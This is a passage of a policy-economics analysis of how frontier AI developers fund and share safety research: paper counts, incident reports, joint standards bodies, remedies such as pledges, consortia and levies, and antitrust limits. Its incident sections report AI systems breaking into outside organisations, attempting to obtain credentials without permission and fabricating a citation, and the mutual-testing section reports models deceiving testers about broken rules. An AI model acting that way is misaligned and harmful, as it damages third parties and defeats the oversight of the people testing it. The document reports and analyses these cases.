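| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
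| All nine | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 | 127 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published 90% of the papers. Authorship is about as concentrated as it would be with 3.5 equal contributors. Google DeepMind was the largest contributor in 2023, with more than half of the papers, and Anthropic was the largest in 2025, with about half.

A company with a zero in the table may still do safety work. The count excludes system cards, which is where xAI reported its alignment audit. Some safety work is also practice that rivals cannot use. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the Future of Life Institute that more than ten of its technical staff work on the immediate safety of its products, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules.

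A count of papers misses the open-weight models that some companies release. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, three of the four companies with no safety papers, release such models, as does Alibaba, which has four papers. Outside researchers can study the inside of these models without asking permission. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training. When Anthropic, which has the most safety papers, had copies of Claude look for better training methods, the copies relied on Alibaba's Qwen models for most of their experiments.

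### Safety staff and computing power

Counting safety staff gives a similar ranking but with much less certainty. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a March 2026 column in Mint, reports an estimate by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figures were too low, but none offered its own.

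*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) used a narrower definition and estimated that 604 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety across all the organisations it covered, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai found 254 people at those two companies and xAI together, but it tried to include anyone who makes AI safe for users, even temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward. Many of those jobs produce nothing that another developer could use, so a company can expand its safety staff a great deal without adding to shared research.

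The same caution applies to computing power. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task, to safety monitoring. This monitoring protects people from Anthropic's own systems. OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend 20% of its computing power on safety research, but dissolved the team in charge within a year.

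According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Anthropic began moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects in November 2026. That is nearly as many people as Glass.ai had found there in total. The announcement does not show how many will do research that others can read.

### What the counts miss

Most research at AI companies is never published, which distorts any estimate of how much of it concerns safety. For *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. A reader pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its shorter safety reports.

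Another reader objected that the leading companies rarely publish work that improves their main models, so a company that keeps all such work secret will look devoted to safety. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which makes it look less devoted to safety than it may be. Finke had also heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they found it harder to get permission to publish, and any papers blocked this way would be missing from every count.

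Counts of safety research also depend on what is labeled safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 255 papers on "safety and reliability" from leading AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The Future of Life Institute's stricter list has only 62 for 2023 and 2024 combined. The extra years explain part of the difference, but reliability also covers work that a company would do simply to sell a better product. A developer that wanted to look generous could publish more of that work and call it safety.

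Each paper also counts once, whether it describes a tool that competitors adopt or an experiment that nobody repeats. Petri, one such tool, has probably done more for other developers than several ordinary papers. Arora and colleagues used patent citations to weight corporate science by how much rivals used it, but nobody has published a similar count for AI safety research.

### Incident reports

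KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists three cases from the summer of 2026 in which developers reported break-ins by their own AI. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar break-in on 5 August.

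The timing suggests that one company's report can prompt others to check their own records, a benefit that makes incident reports worth sharing. Google, by contrast, disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. Google may have had other reasons for the delay, but the episode fits the expectation that incident reports are the safety work developers will find easiest to withhold.

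OpenAI went further in September. It disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months, including a fabricated citation and an attempt to obtain credentials without permission. It also published a framework for tracking such cases. The KTVU list has no report from xAI or any Chinese developer, and outsiders cannot tell whether these developers had no comparable incidents or did not publish them.

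### Joint channels

Developers have also set up ways to share safety work directly. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its AI Safety Fund started with a little over $10 million, partly from philanthropists, to pay for research outside the companies. In 2025, the Forum's members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That makes the information a club good, available to members but not to xAI or the Chinese laboratories, which had not joined.

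OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. According to Mint, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real harm. These differences are a good reason for the companies to share their findings.

The agreement OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 would legally commit them to such tests. Rai reports that each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the interface that software developers use, and would keep none of the data. The deal would not cover models that a company uses only internally, although both companies now do much of their research with such models.

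The most ambitious plan is a joint standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and then turned to a body of their own. Their model was FINRA, the organisation through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers.

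*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026, in Chinese) describes an AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. The new body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself, or who could join. They did not expect Meta or most open-source developers to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to smaller competitors. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that the new body would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public concern.

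| Channel | Developers taking part | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | A grant fund and an agreement to share information among members |
| Mutual tests, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Published findings on each other's models |
| Binding test agreement | Anthropic and OpenAI | Still under negotiation in late September 2026 |
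| Joint safety work | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Several weeks of talks by mid-September, leading to the plan for a standards body |
| Standards body | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | A list of possible leaders and duties in late September |

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the companies hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so it was not yet overdue in early December. Still, the table shows that the channels that have produced something require little of their members, while those that would bind their members are recent and unfinished. The three companies that publish 90% of the papers are also the three behind the standards body.

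### What company leaders said in September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the rate at which models become more capable. He asked for common safety standards, international coordination on the rate of progress, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators that access whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who agreed with the direction and had proposed a standards body in July, and Elon Musk of xAI, who wrote "Dario is right".

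In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared the company's cooperation with Anthropic and Google to how airlines help each other with safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should answer for its own products. Wallstreetcn, which published 李's account, also reported that opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had stalled a White House plan for a regulator run jointly with industry.

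Taken at face value, the statements show a shared outlook among four of the six frontier developers. But such statements are easy to make, and the leaders had attached conditions to theirs. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under the same verifiable terms. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own.

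In Askell and colleagues' terms, the companies say they would gain from cooperating with each other but lose by cooperating alone. If that is true, they lack trust, and a way to check on each other would help a great deal. If it is false, setting a condition that China is unlikely to meet soon is a convenient way to avoid cooperating.

The companies' later actions are better evidence than their statements. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Anthropic released new models on 28 September and 7 October, and that OpenAI and Google launched products in the same weeks. But OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns.

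On 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that this is a substantial concession, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic acted alone, without waiting for the conditions of the summer. Its shares rose by 15.9% that day, so investors did not punish it for the delay. Gan's model implies that one developer's restraint achieves little unless others follow, and by early December it was too soon to know whether they would.

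### Researchers outside the companies

Universities, governments and charities do not compete for AI customers, so they have less reason to keep findings private. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted 438 papers on safety and reliability from leading American universities and 255 from the companies. Safety made up 20% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 14% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing and gave little attention to what happens after a model's release. Outsiders will find it hard to fill that gap, because the companies hold the data on how people use their models. Safety's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences has grown quickly since 2023, mostly through researchers with no tie to the developers.

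Some of the safety research done outside the developers depends on their money. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that the UK AI Security Institute created, and that Google DeepMind had a fund distributing between $5 million and $15 million a year. Anthropic pays and mentors new researchers for four months at a time, and gives outside researchers credits, usually worth $1,000, to use its models. The Future of Life Institute found no grants or mentoring programmes for outside safety researchers at the other six companies, so support for outsiders is even more concentrated than publishing.

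The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, may contribute much more to safety research. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, which includes independent testing and basic safety research. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. If a tenth of that $1 billion went to safety research, it would be more than ten times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

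Governments supply shared tools. Anthropic built Petri on one of them, the UK institute's Inspect. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models for the government. Some of the people planning the companies' standards body thought the Center lacked the resources to keep up.

Independent evaluators add information that developers have little reason to publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Transluce, another evaluator, linked AI agents' attempts to hack a Canadian government website with tactics that OpenAI's agents had used before, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Both evaluators need developers' cooperation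 to see more than the public can, which limits how much undisclosed information they can provide.

### When AI agents do the research

Safety research is starting to require less human labor. Chen and colleagues showed in August 2026 that AI agents could find training methods that reduced ten measurable failures in small open models. Anthropic said in September that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from close to zero in February. By "leads", it means that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews the work.

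Lower costs should produce more research without removing free-riding. In the logarithmic model, suppose a unit of research costs c instead of 1. Developers who each have a stake of v fund research until the total reaches v/c, while the joint optimum for N developers is N × v/c. If three developers each have a stake of 30 and the cost halves from 1, the total rises from 30 to 60 and the optimum rises from 90 to 180. The developers still fund a third of the optimum, and free-riding still reduces their joint benefit by about 39.

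Falling costs have a similar effect on single projects, moving free-riding from today's projects to more ambitious ones. In the two-developer example at the start, a project cost 6 and was worth 4 to each developer, so neither would pay for it alone. If agents cut the cost to 3, either developer would gain by paying alone. But a project that used to cost 14 was not worth doing, because its combined value to the two developers was only 8. At half the price, it is worth doing, but neither would fund it alone.

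Making research cheaper also gives developers no reason to publish it. In the spillover example, a firm earned more by keeping its research secret, however much the research had cost. With twelve firms, published research brought in so little that it would be profitable only if agents cut its cost by more than 90%.

Access to agents may be unequal. Leading developers have unreleased models, so their research costs may fall sooner than everyone else's, which would concentrate the supply of research further. But small developers can run rented or open models on problems they would once have left to others. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on failures with a clear score, and people still have to judge the rest. If finding methods becomes easy, each developer could come to rely on others to check them.

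### How the record fits the theories

Olson expected the member with the largest stake to do most of the work for the others. Anthropic has published the most, but only 36% of the total, and Google DeepMind is close behind. The strict logarithmic model, in which one developer funds all the research, does not fit this industry. Having three large contributors fits better with Chamberlin's account, in which developers spend part of what others' work saves them on more research, or with the idea that laboratories need somewhat different research.

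Wealth does not explain who contributes. Meta is far richer than Anthropic was for most of the period, but it published nine papers while Anthropic published 46. The companies' views of the danger fit the ranking better, since the leaders of the three top contributors all back common standards and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg does not. xAI doesn't fit this pattern, because Musk endorsed the call to slow down but his company has no papers on the list.

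One pattern in the table looks like free-riding. In 2025, Anthropic published nine more papers than the year before, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together published nine fewer, which matches the one-for-one replacement that the simplest model predicts. The pattern did not last, because at their pace in early 2026 the other three would each publish more in the full year than in 2025, while Anthropic would publish about as many. Changes of two or three papers can also come from chance, and a different team took over the counting in mid-2025.

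Newer developers mostly contribute less. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023 and have no papers on the list. But Anthropic, the leading contributor, was itself a newcomer in 2021, when its founders left OpenAI because they thought it was too commercial. A developer's age probably matters less than its founders' reasons for starting it.

The total number of papers grew from 22 in 2023 to 41 in 2025 as the field became more crowded, which counts against the prediction that more developers produce less safety research. But budgets, public concern and the models' abilities also grew in those years, so it is unclear what effect the extra competitors had. It is also impossible to tell from these counts how much xAI or DeepSeek would have published if Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published nothing.

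## Which remedies suit a few developers, and which suit many?

Three developers publish most of the safety research that others can use, and nothing obliges them to continue. Developers could promise each other to do more, pool their research or merge. Governments could fund safety research or require developers to fund it. Some of these remedies work only in small groups, and antitrust law restricts others.

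### Voluntary agreements

Nobody can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so economists ask which agreements enforce themselves, meaning that no member would do better by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that such agreements attract many members only when the members would gain little from cooperating.

Suppose each unit of shared research is worth 1 to every developer, and doing q units costs a developer q²/2. A developer that considers only itself does 1 unit. If k developers agree to maximise their joint net benefit, each does k units, because a unit is worth k to the group.

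Suppose that four of twelve developers sign such an agreement. They do 4 units each and the other eight do 1 each, for a total of 24. Each member pays 8 and nets 16. If one member leaves, the remaining three cut back to 3 units each and the total drops to 18, but the one that left pays only 0.5 and nets 17.5, so the agreement of four does not last. In an agreement of three, a member nets 13.5 whether it stays or leaves, so three is the largest size that can hold, however many developers there are.

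| Number of developers | Research with no agreement | Research with the largest agreement that holds | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| 12 | 12 | 18 | 144 |

A voluntary agreement can bring three developers to the joint optimum, but it brings twelve only an eighth of the way there. By this calculation, the three companies planning a standards body are about the largest group that could keep a costly promise.

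Real treaties often have far more members than the theory allows. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, now covers practically every country. Its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave countries a reason to join. AI developers could also reserve a benefit for members of an agreement. A commercial benefit, such as a certificate that business customers ask for, would be better than reserving safety findings, which would leave outsiders' systems more dangerous.

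### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A developer can also promise to contribute only if enough others do. In the earlier example of six developers and a project that costs 6 and is worth 4 to each, each could pledge 1 on condition that all six did. A developer that refused would save 1 but lose 4, because the project would not go ahead. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter similarly charges backers only if pledges reach the target. Likewise, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, had ratified it.

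The condition has to be believable, which is harder in a large group. Suppose the twelve developers in the table each pledge the joint optimum of 12 units, provided that everyone signs. Each would get 72, compared with 11.5 without an agreement. If one refused, the other eleven could still get 61.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to drop the condition. The one that refused would then get 121.5. With three developers, the two left behind would gain only 0.5 each over having no agreement, so their threat to call everything off is more credible. A neutral party that holds the money and returns it if the target is missed, as crowdfunding sites do, would help a group of any size.

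Conditional pledges could also slow a race. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops training it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work until someone has investigated and put precautions in place. An outside evaluator can check whether a model failed, so developers don't have to rely on their rivals' reports.

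This scheme suits a small group better too. If each developer had a 5% chance of failing such a test in a given year, everyone would have to pause in 14% of years with three developers and in 46% of years with twelve. The developers would also stop publishing related research during a pause, so the scheme increases caution but reduces sharing.

### Research consortia

Competitors can jointly fund research that each would otherwise do alone or not at all. The best-known example is SEMATECH, which 14 American chipmakers founded in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese companies. Members paid 1% of their semiconductor sales, subject to a minimum and a maximum, and the federal government added about $100 million a year.

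Irwin and Klenow (1996) argued in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* that a consortium could raise its members' research spending by committing them to more of the research that leaks to rivals, or lower it by letting them share results and stop repeating each other's work. They compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip firms and estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year.

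That favours the second explanation. The members may have learned as much as before for less money, but the consortium did not make them spend more. An AI safety consortium could have the same effect. It would free scarce researchers from writing the same tests in several laboratories, but it would not by itself fund work that no laboratory wants to pay for. To fund that work, members would have to agree on a minimum budget as well as on sharing. They would also have to keep some duplication, since a second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes.

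SEMATECH's members were wary of revealing their manufacturing methods, and the consortium turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI developers might likewise find it easier to jointly fund testing tools that a third party maintains, as Meridian Labs does with Petri, than to pool their training methods.

Members must also decide who sees the results. Suppose that six developers each pay 2 towards a project that is worth 4 to any developer that can use it. If only members get the results, a developer that stayed out would save 2 but lose 4, so it joins. If the results are open, it would save 2 and lose nothing as long as the others went ahead. Keeping the results within the group therefore makes recruiting easier, but it leaves outsiders less safe. The effect on recruiting matters more as the group grows and each member's absence becomes less noticeable.

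Delayed publication is a compromise. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it some months later. A consortium could similarly give its members early access to methods that also make models more capable, while publishing tests and incident reports immediately.

### Public money

Governments can fund safety research directly, but developers may respond by spending less. Warr (1983) proved in *The private provision of a public good is independent of the distribution of income* that moving income between contributors does not change the total, a result Bergstrom, Blume and Varian later extended. Taxing the contributors to pay for the same good works the same way. In the earlier example, three developers, each with a budget of 100 units, together supply 23.1 units of research. If a government takes 5 units from each and spends the 15 on research, each developer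 cuts its own contribution by exactly 5, and the total stays at 23.1. If other taxpayers provide the 15 units instead, the total rises only to 24.2.

This displacement, called crowding out, stops when developers have nothing left to cut, so it matters less in a large group that divides a market, because such a group contributes little anyway. The table shows the effect of a public fund that pays for 40 units of research, and the matching grant that would reach the joint optimum. It uses the logarithmic model, with developers that split a stake of 90 and a joint optimum of 90.

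| Number of developers | Research without public money | Research with a fund of 40 | Added by the fund | Matching grant that reaches the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 2 for every 1 a developer spends |
| 6 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 5 for every 1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 40 | 32.5 | 11 for every 1 |

Crowding out is also weaker when people have other reasons to give. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993), Andreoni found that laboratory subjects cut their voluntary contributions by only about 71 cents for each dollar they were compelled to contribute. Public funders can avoid much of the problem by paying for work that developers would not fund themselves, such as research on harms that fall mostly on outsiders.

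### Matching grants and levies

A matching grant avoids crowding out because developers receive it only when they spend their own money. If a government adds 2 for every 1 that a developer spends, a unit of research costs the developer a third of its full price. Three developers then fund three times as much research as they would without the grant, paying for 30 of the 90 units themselves. With twelve developers, the government would have to pay for 82.5 of the 90 units, which is nearly all of them. Matching therefore suits a few large developers, while direct funding suits many small ones.

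A developer might collect a grant for work it would have done anyway to improve its product, and call that work safety research. Funding only tools and results that others can download would make this harder, because outsiders could then judge what the grant paid for.

A levy makes every developer pay into a common fund. American cattle sellers, for example, must pay one dollar a head towards research and advertising for beef. Olson thought very large groups needed such coercion. If each of the twelve developers in the table paid 5, the fund could buy 60 units instead of the 7.5 they would supply voluntarily. Each would be about 11 better off, although none would pay the 5 unless forced to.

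Companies may object that officials would spend the money badly, because the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers. The fund could pay those people too, if they agree to publish, or buy outsiders access to the models.

A government could also address racing more directly by requiring each developer to spend more on making its own systems safe, but Gan finds that this is only part of what is needed. If every laboratory in the 18-month scenario had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If the laboratories also followed a common pace, it would fall to about 4%.

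### Merging developers

If having many developers causes free-riding, a government could reduce their number. A single developer serving the whole market could not leave safety research to others and would have no domestic rival to race. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the single American effort that built the atomic bomb. It is also a warning, because the United States started it to build the bomb before Germany did and continued after Germany surrendered.

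Forethought examined what would happen if Western governments merged their AI projects. It expected less racing between Western companies, though teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could also slow several separate projects. The effect on the race with China was unclear. Pooled computing power could give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and Americans who had created a project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

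The effect on security was also uncertain, because a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but would attract more serious attacks.

Forethought's strongest objection to a single project was that it could concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise and motive to expose each other's malpractice, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its most advanced AI to itself. Its leaders could more easily give that AI hidden loyalties, and in the worst case a small group could use it to seize control of the country. A government could limit the project's legal powers and let other companies sell services based on its models. But the government could later withdraw these protections, whereas a company cannot choose to have no competitors. Forethought guessed that merging would probably do more harm than good,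 but was very uncertain.

Merging would also reduce the variety of research, because fewer developers would work independently on each problem. A single project could run several teams, but the teams would share managers, data and probably assumptions. The project might also publish less, because it would have no competitors to impress.

Mergers among the followers would reduce this kind of variety less, because those companies publish little safety research now. The mergers would not add much to shared research either, because the largest stake would stay the same. Their benefit would be that fewer separate groups have to apply precautions properly.

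### Antitrust law

Some of these remedies require agreements between competitors, which American antitrust law restricts. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and the Clayton Act forbids mergers that harm competition. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the motive, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output.

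A joint promise to slow AI development could count as an agreement to limit output. Felstead compares four forms of the pausing scheme:

- If each developer decides for itself to pause, the antitrust risk is small, because there is no agreement.
- If developers sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable.
- If each signs with the same independent auditor, which tells all of them when to pause, a court might still see a coordinated limit on output, though objective tests would help the developers' case.
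- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs argue the companies' leaders agreed on 12 September to slow down, when three of them publicly welcomed Dario Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs say a slower industry would make their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to any company slowing down by itself. They will probably have difficulty proving an agreement, since public endorsements of an idea are weaker evidence than a contract.

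In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and Sam Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" refers to the suspicion that large companies want rules that keep smaller ones out.

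Antitrust specialists mostly side with Altman on the exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of experts opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. They welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a planned agreement in advance. One pointed out that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that courts could accept less competition in exchange for safety at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court struck down engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that low bids would endanger the public.

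Joint research carries much less legal risk than a joint slowdown. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that a court would view an agreement to slow down very differently from joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects this joint work. If the partners notify the government, they face actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that companies have more room for collective safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Developers also need no waiver to publish a paper, so the lack of one is a better excuse for not slowing down together than for not sharing research.

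The law may be stricter when developers are few. Under guidelines they withdrew in 2024, the agencies would not normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three other independent efforts had comparable resources. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had worked together, the other three frontier developers might have been just enough to meet that test. In an industry with only three developers, a consortium of all three would have failed it. So a small group can reach an agreement more easily, but has to show more carefully that the agreement leaves enough competition.

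### What the White House Accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not require its signatories to fund or share safety research. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which concerns safety practice.

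Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. It also promised an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This last commitment comes closest to sharing research, but each company can still decide what to bring to the meetings.

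The Accord is voluntary. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to dates for some of its steps. They are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

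These steps could still produce some shared knowledge. An auditor that works for several companies will learn which controls fail and, if its contracts allow, could share those lessons without naming the companies. This would work best with many developers, since each additional client adds to what the auditor knows.

The Accord leaves open whether its steps should later become law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, employee-like access for evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Such laws would bind every developer in the country, which a voluntary agreement among twelve could not do. All five principles concern how companies build and check their own systems, so a levy or a public fund for shared research would need a separate law.
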